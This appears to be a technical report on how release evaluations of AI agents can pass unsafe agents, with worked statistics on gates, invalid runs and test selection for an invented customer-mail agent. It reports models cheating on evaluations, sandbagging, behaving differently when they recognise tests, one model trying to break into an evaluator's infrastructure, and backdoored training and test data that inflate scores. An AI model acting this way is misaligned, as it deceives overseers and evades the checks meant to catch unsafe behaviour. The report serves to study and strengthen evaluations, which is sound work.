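# How agent evaluations pass unsafe agents: bypassed gates, biased tests, flaky results and tampered test data

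## What a release evaluation is and how it can pass an unsafe agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, such as a mail account, a database or a command line. Before a company releases an agent, or a new version of one, to customers, its engineers usually run it on prepared test cases and check what it did. This testing is a *release evaluation* when its results help decide whether to release the agent. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the test cases, runs the agent on them, scores the runs and combines the scores. The *release gate* is the rule for deciding from those results whether to release the agent, hold it or withdraw it.

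A *false pass* occurs when a gate approves an agent that violates the safety standard the gate is meant to enforce. A *false alarm* is the opposite mistake, in which the harness marks a harmless run as unsafe or the gate stops an agent that meets the standard. False alarms tend to be discovered because someone who wants the agent released investigates the delay, whereas a false pass gives nobody a reason to investigate.

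The field has few settled rules for release evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance for comment in January 2026, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Most published measurements of harness faults come from public capability benchmarks, which compare models by skill, so we can only infer how those findings apply to release decisions.

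*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate in use on a marketing assistant that was still in internal testing. Each merge of new code triggered the test suite, and the gate compared five measures with fixed thresholds: task success, memory of the conversation, response time, safety (at least 95% of safety tests passed) and the share of answers that cited evidence where they should. The gate promoted builds that met all five thresholds, rejected builds that missed one badly, and held the rest for an engineer. Over 38 runs it promoted the build 36 times and rejected it twice. In both rejected runs, only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence, against a required 80%, while task success was 100% and safety was 97%. When Maiorano recomputed the decisions without the evidence measure, both builds passed. Two rejections in one system cannot show how often gates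 fail, but they do show that a gate stops an agent only for faults the suite measures.

OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. Some of its evaluations were blocking, meaning that a failure stops the launch, but it used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress, so a bad result on those would not necessarily have stopped the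 launch. GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a chat model and not fully an agent, but the case fits the definition of a false pass because OpenAI's review let through conduct that its own written standard for model behaviour discouraged.

### One test case, from fixture to gate

The *mail agent* is an invented agent that answers customer email for a company. It reads each message, looks up the customer's account and writes a reply. Its unsafe act is to send customer data to an address that an attacker has planted in a message. This is an example of what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent will read. CAISI considers many current agents vulnerable to it.

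The *fixtures* of a test case for this agent are everything engineers prepare in advance: the message with the planted instruction, a mock mailbox, a mock customer database, and a label for which outcome counts as unsafe. Each of these can make the test easier to pass than it looks. The planted instruction may be so crude that no agent would follow it, the database may contain no customer data to leak, or somebody may have edited the label since the last run.

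The harness then loads the agent, which consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, and that the tested agent should work roughly like the one in production. If the tested scaffold requires confirmation before every outgoing message and the released one does not, the evaluation has passed a different agent from the one released.

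The run takes place in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should keep the agent's actions away from real systems and keep outside information away from the agent. Either barrier can fail. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. When outside information reaches the agent, the failure is less dramatic but does more to corrupt scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

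During the run, the mail agent may crash, reach its time limit or answer another message first, and so never open the message with the planted address. A harness that checks only for unsafe acts will record such a run as safe. An agent can also pass by chance, because it can behave differently on the same case from one run to the next.

The harness saves a *transcript*, the record of messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. A transcript can be incomplete, and what an agent writes in it can differ from what the agent did. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the mail agent, the worrying case is the reverse, where the transcript ends with a polite, correct reply to the customer but the mock outbox also holds a second message.

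The run is then scored. A scorer written in code might search the outbox for the planted address, or a *judge*, a language model that reads the run and labels or scores it, might decide whether the agent disclosed anything. Code can miss a disclosure in a form its author did not foresee, and a judge can miss one in a long transcript. If the agent can write to the files that the scorer uses, the score may no longer depend on the agent's conduct at all.

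The harness then combines the scores of all runs into an aggregate. Someone has to decide whether a crashed run counts as safe, unsafe or missing, and whether a failure that disappears on a second attempt still counts. The gate then compares the aggregate with its limit. Even if the aggregate is correct, an unsafe agent can still pass if the limit is too loose, a manager can overrule it, or a team may repeat the evaluation until it gets a result it likes.

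### When a high score reassures and when a low one does

Whether an error makes release more or less likely depends on what the evaluation is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs certain tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in certain ways. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance deals largely with capability and does not cover propensity or agent evaluations, so it gives a team building a gate for the mail agent only part of what it needs.

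The mail agent's suite is a safety-behaviour test, a kind of propensity evaluation. In this test, a high share of safe runs is reassuring, so anything that inflates that share helps an unsafe agent pass. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could, for example, break into a protected network, so a low score is reassuring. A model that performs below its ability looks safer than it is, while one that reaches the answer by a shortcut looks more dangerous than it is.

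METR (2026), a report from the non-profit evaluator of that name, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement and used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Counting every run with cheating as a failure can also understate what a model can do, because the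 model might have been able to solve the task properly.

Underperformance is harder to handle because the score doesn't show it. It can come from weak elicitation, where the evaluators' prompts, tools or settings fail to bring out an ability the model has, or from sandbagging, where the model conceals its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to do badly on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those models. Using transcripts, prompting and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

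Further training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that were not deliberately trained to sandbag. The experiment also used only ten models and one detection team, too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, it shows that a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weak evidence of safety unless the evaluators have seriously tried to raise it.

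### Bypass, exploitation and plain error

A person or the agent can cause a false pass, or it can happen by accident. In a deliberate bypass, someone who wants the agent released changes the fixtures, trains the model on the test cases or reports only the best of several evaluations. Taylor and colleagues also mention that bad actors could train a model specifically to subvert dangerous-capability evaluations.

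An agent can also exploit an evaluation on its own. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs for such cases. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement's validity. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended work. On an internal set of tasks about exploiting known software vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. The models had crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the intended vulnerability. On two public benchmarks, the figures for each type of cheating were between 0.1% and 0.3%, which are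 also lower bounds.

The definition deliberately leaves out the model's motives. In NIST's *Background* to the same work, CAISI explains that it does not ask whether the model understood that a solution was off limits. The validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. This settles many arguments about whether an agent "really" cheated. If the mail agent behaves well only because it has recognised the test messages as artificial, it has broken no rule and may have concealed nothing, but the suite no longer measures how it treats real mail.

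AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* instead defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through actions that are out of scope or against the rules of the task, and it counts attempts whether or not they succeed. All five models it analysed attempted to cheat, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs according to figures that The Decoder reported. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's, which count successful solutions. A failed attempt does not distort the capability score, but it is evidence about the agent's behaviour, so a safety gate should take it into account.

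Evaluators probably don't suspect simple errors in their tests as often as they should. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Had this been a dangerous-capability test, the first score would have understated the model's capability by more than half. Anthropic also describes tasks in METR's suite that told agents to optimise to a stated threshold but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that ignored the instruction scored better than models that followed it. This fault would be especially serious in a test of whether an agent follows instructions.

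The three causes need different remedies: control over who can change the tests and the gate, barriers between agent and scorer, and ordinary checking. But the causes can overlap. AISI's most striking case of cheating occurred on a task that its staff had accidentally misconfigured and that no model could solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Reading transcripts can reveal all three causes, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends it for finding both cheating and basic faults in tools and tasks.

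### The mail agent in numbers

Suppose the mail agent's suite has 200 test cases and the harness runs each one once. The agent sends customer data to the planted address half the time in 20 of the cases and never in the other 180. The gate allows at most 4 unsafe runs, a rate of 2%. The agent's true rate on this suite is 5% (20 × 0.5 / 200), which exceeds that limit, so any approval is a false pass.

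A faultless harness will record 10 unsafe runs on average. The number varies by chance, and the gate passes the agent whenever it comes to 4 or fewer. If *X* is the number of unsafe runs, the binomial distribution gives

P(X ≤ 4) = (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%.

The terms in the bracket count the ways 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 20 risky cases can turn out unsafe, and 2²⁰ is the total number of possible outcomes. So even a perfect harness passes this agent about once in 170 evaluations, and only an increase above that rate can be attributed to a fault. The pass rate also depends on the limit for unsafe runs. A 95% safety threshold like Maiorano's would allow 10 unsafe runs in these 200 cases, and the same agent would pass 59% of the time.

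The calculation assumes no false alarms. If the harness wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the gate would catch the mail agent slightly more often, but it would also stop a perfectly safe agent in about 5% of evaluations.

It also assumes that the 20 risky cases are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. This assumption is less likely to hold, because engineers often write many cases from one template, and Anthropic warns that runs which share an environment can fail together. In the extreme case, the agent has an equal chance of falling for all 20 messages or for none. The average is still 10 unsafe runs, but the gate now passes the agent half the time.

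## Choosing test cases and counting the runs that matter

The calculation for the mail agent depends on the assumptions that the 200 cases include the situations in which the agent would do harm, and that every run reaches the planted message. The first assumption depends on how engineers choose the cases, and the second on how the harness handles runs that stop early. If either assumption is false, a gate can approve an unsafe agent even if the scorer judges every run correctly.

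### Deriving cases from the agent's tools, permissions and users

Borrowing cases from published benchmarks is the quickest way to fill a suite, but it leaves gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares how 40 benchmarks of agents' conduct cover ten categories of risk. The coverage was broad but often shallow, and the benchmarks tested outside pressure, such as malicious users and planted instructions, much more than faults that arise inside the agent. For example, when a long conversation fills the model's context window, the scaffold may replace the earlier part with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A suite that contains only short conversations will never trigger this fault.

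Many benchmarks also put the danger in the request itself, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests is most likely to notice it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions, where the danger lies in the surroundings or the result. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to forward a document that happens to contain confidential credentials. The researchers counted a task as harmful if any of three runs ended in harm. By that measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and most other agents did so in more than 90%. When the researchers rewrote the instructions as openly malicious, the rates fell substantially.

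Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, found an even wider gap for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It acted unsafely in 30% of the tasks with a malicious user and 85.7% of those with a benign one. A team that tested it only with malicious users would have greatly underestimated how often it acted unsafely.

The alternative is to derive test cases from what the agent can do. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with general principles, such as protecting the user's interests, and uses the agent's range of tasks, available actions and interfaces with people to turn each principle into specific violations that an evaluator can observe. It then lists the places where an attacker could influence the agent: the user's instructions, the environment, the agent's memory, the results its tools return and its governing instructions. Finally, it inserts the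 hazard into an ordinary task, such as ordering food. Across 750 tasks, seven agents had average violation rates between 25% and 60%. Some of the models had looked safe on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents openly harmful tasks.

For the mail agent, the same procedure might begin like this:

| What the agent has | What could go wrong | A test case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to incoming mail | A stranger's text contains instructions | A complaint with a forwarding address planted halfway down |
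| Access to the customer database | The agent looks up the wrong person | Two customers share a name, and one asks about "my last order" |
| Permission to send without approval | A reply goes to someone with no right to it | A client's former employee asks for the client's invoices |
| Memory of earlier messages | A safety rule drops out of the summary | A thread long enough for the scaffold to shorten it |
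| Users who press for quick answers | The agent skips an identity check | A customer's spouse asks for account details and says it is urgent |

The suite from the first section covers only the top row, so the team should record the other four as untested, however well the agent does on the suite. The team should also revise the list whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission. If the company later lets the mail agent issue refunds, the old suite will still run and produce a score, but none of its cases will involve a refund.

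### Easy cases, old failures and public cases

A suite can include every hazard and still hide a failure among easy cases. All of the mail agent's 10 expected unsafe runs come from 20 of its 200 cases. If engineers add 300 cases that it handles safely, its true unsafe rate falls from 5% to 2% (10 / 500), and it meets the limit without having changed. The gate would then allow 10 unsafe runs and would pass the agent 59% of the time. Separate limits for each hazard prevent this, because the extra cases no longer lower the unsafe rate for the hazards the agent handles badly.

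Engineers can't always tell which cases are easy, since a safe result may depend on some detail of the scenario. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), researchers changed one circumstance of a scenario at a time. Removing human oversight made the agent behave unsafely in 45 of 86 cases where it had behaved safely. In some, the agent had first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but released it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. Chance probably explains a few of these reversals but not most, because increasing the scale of the possible harm reversed only 14 of 78 safe cases.

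Teams also build test cases from past failures. These are useful for checking that a known fault has not come back, but they are poor predictors of how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach at OpenAI with a sample of ordinary use. The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the sample had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour were barely better than chance, at 54% on the same categories.

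Old failures show how the new model handles its predecessor's weak points, but reveal little about how often users will run into them or about weaknesses that only the new model has. Ordinary traffic has limits too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, and it underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. A gate for the mail agent therefore needs both ordinary mail, to estimate how often the agent errs, and written attacks, to find rare, serious errors, with a separate rate for each.

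Another weakness of published cases is that they can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on a test message and its approved response may repeat that response without handling new messages any more carefully. One check is to write private cases to the same specification and compare the agent's results on the two sets. If the agent does much better on the public cases, it may have learned them, and only the private result should count towards the release decision.

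### Cases the model can recognise as tests

A model can notice that a case is a test even if the case has been kept private. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. This ability complicates a release decision because an agent may behave differently in tests and in use, like the mail agent that behaves well only when it recognises messages as artificial.

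The problem became prominent in 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts that covert behaviour became less common after the training, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

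By 2026, researchers had better measurements of how recognisable tests are. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked it to tell evaluations from real use. In each group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It identified private tests as readily as public ones. The clues were mostly in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

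Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 records and found that all of them did much better than chance at telling tests from real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each closed-source developer's newest model scored highest among that developer's models.

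A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the caution, because an obvious hazard could cause both. In one episode, though, the model identified the environment as a simulated test, guessed that it was expected to go ahead with a hazardous pour, and did so.

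Another approach is to make the tests more realistic and see whether the results change. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the environment for the model being tested. The first model revised each of its moves using criticism from a copy of the tested model. With these revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. A figure of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

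After the audits were redrafted to be more realistic, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. Awareness of being tested can't explain all of this, because the redrafting also changed what the audits contained. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had been drastic action in response to blunt provocation, such as emailing a regulator unasked, and the realistic audits no longer provoked it that way. The same model could therefore pass or fail a gate depending on how realistic the test cases are.

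The mail agent's cases would be easy to recognise as tests if every mailbox held a single message from an obviously invented customer. Engineers can instead start from real mail with the personal details replaced, leave in the newsletters and half-finished threads, and use the production scaffold. Simulated tools are harder to get right, but Williams and colleagues made progress on coding tasks inside OpenAI by using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a second model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

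A team can also repeat the recognition test on its own suite by asking the model to sort a mix of test and real runs. If the model correctly identifies nearly all the test cases, the safe rate describes how the agent behaves in recognisable tests, and the team needs other evidence of how it behaves with real mail.

### Runs that stop before the danger

An agent can only fail a safety test if its run gets as far as the hazard. The *reach rate* is the share of runs that reach the point where the unsafe act is possible. Suppose a suite has *N* runs, of which *n* reach that point and *x* are unsafe. Then

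x / N = (n / N) × (x / n).

Some harnesses count a run as safe even if the agent never reached the point where it could act unsafely. The unsafe rate they report is the rate among runs that reached that point, multiplied by the fraction of runs that reached it. An agent can therefore lower its reported unsafe rate by crashing before that point more often.

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran seven models on 356 tasks in closed environments with real tools, including a browser, a file system and a command line. Between about 35% and 49% of the tasks failed before the safety-relevant point, usually because the agent could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. For example, an agent that fails to download a file never reads the instructions that would lead it astray. The benchmark's rule-based scorer inspects the final state of the environment and counts such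 a run as safe. A judge model labelled these runs separately as failures. In a sample of GPT-4o runs, however, it found about twice as many failures as human annotators did, so a team also has to check the measured share of runs that reach the safety-relevant point.

When calculating unsafe rates, Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded tasks in which the agent failed early. DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe in 62.8% of the remaining tasks and GPT-5 in 52.6%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed early in 48.9% of all tasks, compared with 34.8% for GPT-5. If the researchers had counted those failures as safe, the unsafe rates would have been about 32% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 would then have appeared slightly safer, even though it was unsafe more often when it had the chance.

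All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents probably get further in tasks like these, but that does not remove the problem. If a new version of an agent navigates websites better, it will meet more of the hazards in an old suite, and its unsafe rate may rise even though it behaves the same way at each hazard. The earlier version may have scored well partly because it failed to reach the hazards.

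The mail agent shows what this does to a gate. Suppose its reach rate is 60%, because the other runs crash or reach their time limit before the agent opens the planted message. In each of the 20 risky cases, the chance of a recorded leak falls from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The harness now expects 6 unsafe runs instead of 10, and the binomial distribution for 20 cases gives

P(X ≤ 4) = 0.001 + 0.007 + 0.028 + 0.072 + 0.130 ≈ 24%.

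When every run reached the planted message, the agent had a 0.6% chance of passing. It now passes about 40 times as often, although it is no safer.

The result also depends on which messages the agent fails to open. Suppose the 20 risky messages sit in long threads, so the agent opens only 30% of them but 63% of the rest. The overall reach rate is still about 60%, but the expected number of unsafe runs is only 3, and the agent passes 83% of the time. Engineers should therefore report the reach rate for each hazard separately.

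Applying the 2% limit only to the runs that reached the message removes most of the error. With about 120 such runs, the gate would allow 2 unsafe ones, and in the first example the agent would pass about 4% of the time. That is still more often than with a full set of runs, because fewer runs provide less evidence.

The harness needs a definite sign that a run has reached the hazard. For the mail agent, the mock mailbox can log when the agent opens the planted message, which is more reliable than asking a judge afterwards whether it did. Refusals need their own label. If a user asks outright for another customer's data, the hazard is present from the first message, so an agent that declines at once has passed.

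Ding and colleagues reported how often an agent attempted a task as well as how often it caused harm, to distinguish refusal from inability. The open-source agents they tested never explicitly refused a task. One of them, OpenCUA-72B, had a lower harm rate than a smaller related model in two categories, which the researchers attributed to confusion over several steps rather than refusal. They also stopped the Claude agents after 15 steps and the open-source models after 20, so a harmful act that needed a sixteenth step could not appear in the Claude results.

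### Scoring invalid runs both ways

Some runs produce no usable result, for example because the agent's output is garbled, the harness loses a log, or a tool returns nothing. Leaving these runs out can bias the score, because they are often not a random sample. Evaluators can instead calculate the score twice, counting every invalid run as safe the first time and as unsafe the second. The score that a complete set of runs would have given must lie between the two results.

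Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this in an audit of agent-safety benchmarks. One of these was InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in the data its tools return. The researchers ran 22 models on the same 300 items, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. If *v* outputs are valid and *s* of those are safe, the lower limit of the safe share is *s* / 300 and the upper limit is (*s* + 300 − *v*) / 300. The distance between them is always the share of invalid outputs. Five of the models show how much this can vary:

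| Model | Valid outputs | Safe share of valid outputs | Invalid counted as unsafe | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 | 59.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 238 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B produced 116 valid outputs, of which 37 were safe. It followed the planted instruction in about two thirds of its valid runs, yet counting its 184 invalid outputs as safe would rank it as safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's result hardly depends on how invalid outputs are counted, because it had only three. Across the audit, models with better scores on general-knowledge tests tended to produce more valid outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so leaving out the invalid ones would not affect all models equally.

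A gate can base its decision on the two figures. It rejects the agent if the unsafe rate exceeds the limit even when all invalid runs are counted as safe, and approves it only if the rate stays within the limit when they are all counted as unsafe. Otherwise it holds the agent until the engineers fix what made the runs invalid and run the missing cases. Suppose 80 of the mail agent's 200 runs never reach the planted message and 4 of the other 120 are unsafe. A gate that used only the simple count, 4 of 200 or 2%, would approve the agent. Counting the 80 runs both ways gives a range of 2% to 42%, so this gate holds it.

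This rule is strict, because an agent can pass only if at most 4 of its 200 runs are unsafe or incomplete. Some teams will find it impractical for long tasks that often break down, but the range still shows them how much an approval would depend on runs that tested nothing. The range does not include chance variation.

### Constant answers and borrowed scores

The rest of the audit by Wang and colleagues concerns a different mistake, taking one benchmark score as a measure of an agent's general safety. They ran four benchmarks with the official code and scorers on up to 22 models, though only five completed the fourth, AgentDojo. InjecAgent and AgentHarm test models acting as agents. In R-Judge, the model only labels stored records of other agents' runs as safe or unsafe.

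R-Judge's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of truly unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, because it finds every unsafe record, and a precision equal to π, the share of unsafe records in the set. Its F1 score is 2π / (1 + π). In the version of the set that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records were unsafe, so π = 0.527 and F1 = 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records, whereas balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records,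 would give the constant answer 0.5.

Before relying on any score, a team should work out what a constant answer, the same for every case, would score. Which constant answer is most misleading depends on the measure and the mix of cases. If 5% of the mail agent's runs are unsafe, a judge that calls every run safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the leaks. Similarly, an agent can avoid every leak by sending no mail. The suite therefore needs ordinary messages that the agent has to answer properly. Running a null agent, one that does nothing useful, will show whether such behaviour earns a good score.

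Wang and colleagues also compared the 18 models that had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and found that the three benchmarks ranked them differently. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so this does not make any of them wrong. Li, Fung and colleagues had reached a similar result with 12 models and four benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.10.

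Small comparisons can also suggest relationships that are not there. Among the first seven models in the audit, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The closest relationship Wang and colleagues found was between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The correlation was 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge. This is unsurprising, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

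The audit's benchmark comparisons use models from 2024 and 2025, and each model ran only once on each benchmark, so we don't know how much the scores would change on a second run. The audit also did not measure harm in real use. It is good evidence that one safety score cannot stand in for another, but not evidence about how current models rank.

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and one of the worst InjecAgent scores, 0.32. AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so a weak model can score well partly because it cannot finish the task. A company that used AgentHarm alone as its release gate could choose this model for a mail agent, even though the model readily follows instructions planted in the data it reads.

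## Protecting the test data from tampering and decay

Even when engineers have chosen good cases and counted the runs correctly, the data behind the cases may have changed since they wrote them. A *poisoned fixture* is test data that somebody has deliberately altered to make the harness produce a wrong verdict. *Decay* can have the same effect unintentionally, for example when a website changes or a mock service no longer matches the real one. Someone who tampers with the data can target the most important cases, whereas decay affects cases more or less at random.

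### What an altered fixture does to a verdict

Labels are the simplest target. If someone edits the label of one of the mail agent's cases so that the planted address passes for the customer's own, the agent can leak data to that address and the harness will record a safe run. Suppose someone does this to 10 of the 20 cases in which the agent leaks half the time, and the harness has no other fault. Only 10 cases can now produce an unsafe verdict, and

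P(X ≤ 4) = (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 2¹⁰ = 386 / 1,024 ≈ 38%.

Before the change, the agent passed 0.6% of the time. Altering 10 labels at random would have raised that only to about 1%, because on average only one of them would have belonged to a risky case. To tamper effectively, someone therefore has to know where the agent fails, which anyone who can read earlier results can find out.

Reference answers have a similar weakness. If a reference answer contains another customer's account number, a scorer that compares the agent's reply with it will give full marks to a reply that leaks the number. Many judges also receive a few scored examples in their instructions. An example that marks a disclosure as safe could shift the judge's verdict on all 200 cases, while an altered label affects only one case.

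A mock service can hide unsafe behavior, as an empty customer database would, but it can also reward it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) built a coding benchmark in which every test server presented a security certificate that a careful program would reject, so an agent could pass only by writing code that switched off certificate checks. Such code exposes its users' traffic to interception, but the scorer checked only whether the page had loaded.

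Roesner and Kohno gave this benchmark to agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after each round of tests. One system, Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often led it to disable certificate checks even in ordinary tasks. This behavior often persisted after further rounds on clean benchmarks. The attack was far from reliable, though. Roesner and Kohno dropped three of their five candidate flaws early on, and the attack worked on another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after they changed one of its internal prompts, which their hypothetical attacker could not do.

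### Who could alter the data

An insider has the easiest access. In many companies, an engineer under pressure to release the agent can edit the test cases as freely as the agent's code. An outside supplier can alter data before the company receives it, by publishing a new dataset or software package or circulating a doctored copy of a well-known one. An earlier run can also change the data a later run depends on, with no human involved.

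A supplier who provides training data as well as tests can compromise a model and also inflate its benchmark score. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two small language models on data containing a *backdoor*, a hidden link between a trigger in the input and a response the attacker wants. In one scenario, the attacker also controlled the test set and planted a cue to the right answer in both the training and test data. Benchmark scores rose by 15 to 47 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. This happened even though the developer had kept the two datasets separate, as good practice requires.

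Screening the data for odd text did not help much. Wu and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At a setting that wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, so a filter that flags unusually predictable text might do better. Wu and colleagues tested question answering and text classification, not agents, and ran each configuration only once.

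There appears to be no public case of someone deliberately poisoning the data of a release evaluation. The known disputes are milder. Wu and colleagues recount that Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, disclosed that OpenAI had funded it after OpenAI had announced its results. They also recount that press reports have accused some developers of training on test data. Neither dispute involved altered fixtures.

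The lack of known cases of tampering is weak reassurance, because few people have looked for them. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) compiled 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users. They chose the term "failure mode" over "threat" because it does not imply an attacker. Their scoring system also relies on benchmark authors' unverified reports of which precautions they follow. The threat to release gates is therefore inferred from experiments and from who has access to the data.

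### Judges with a hidden trigger

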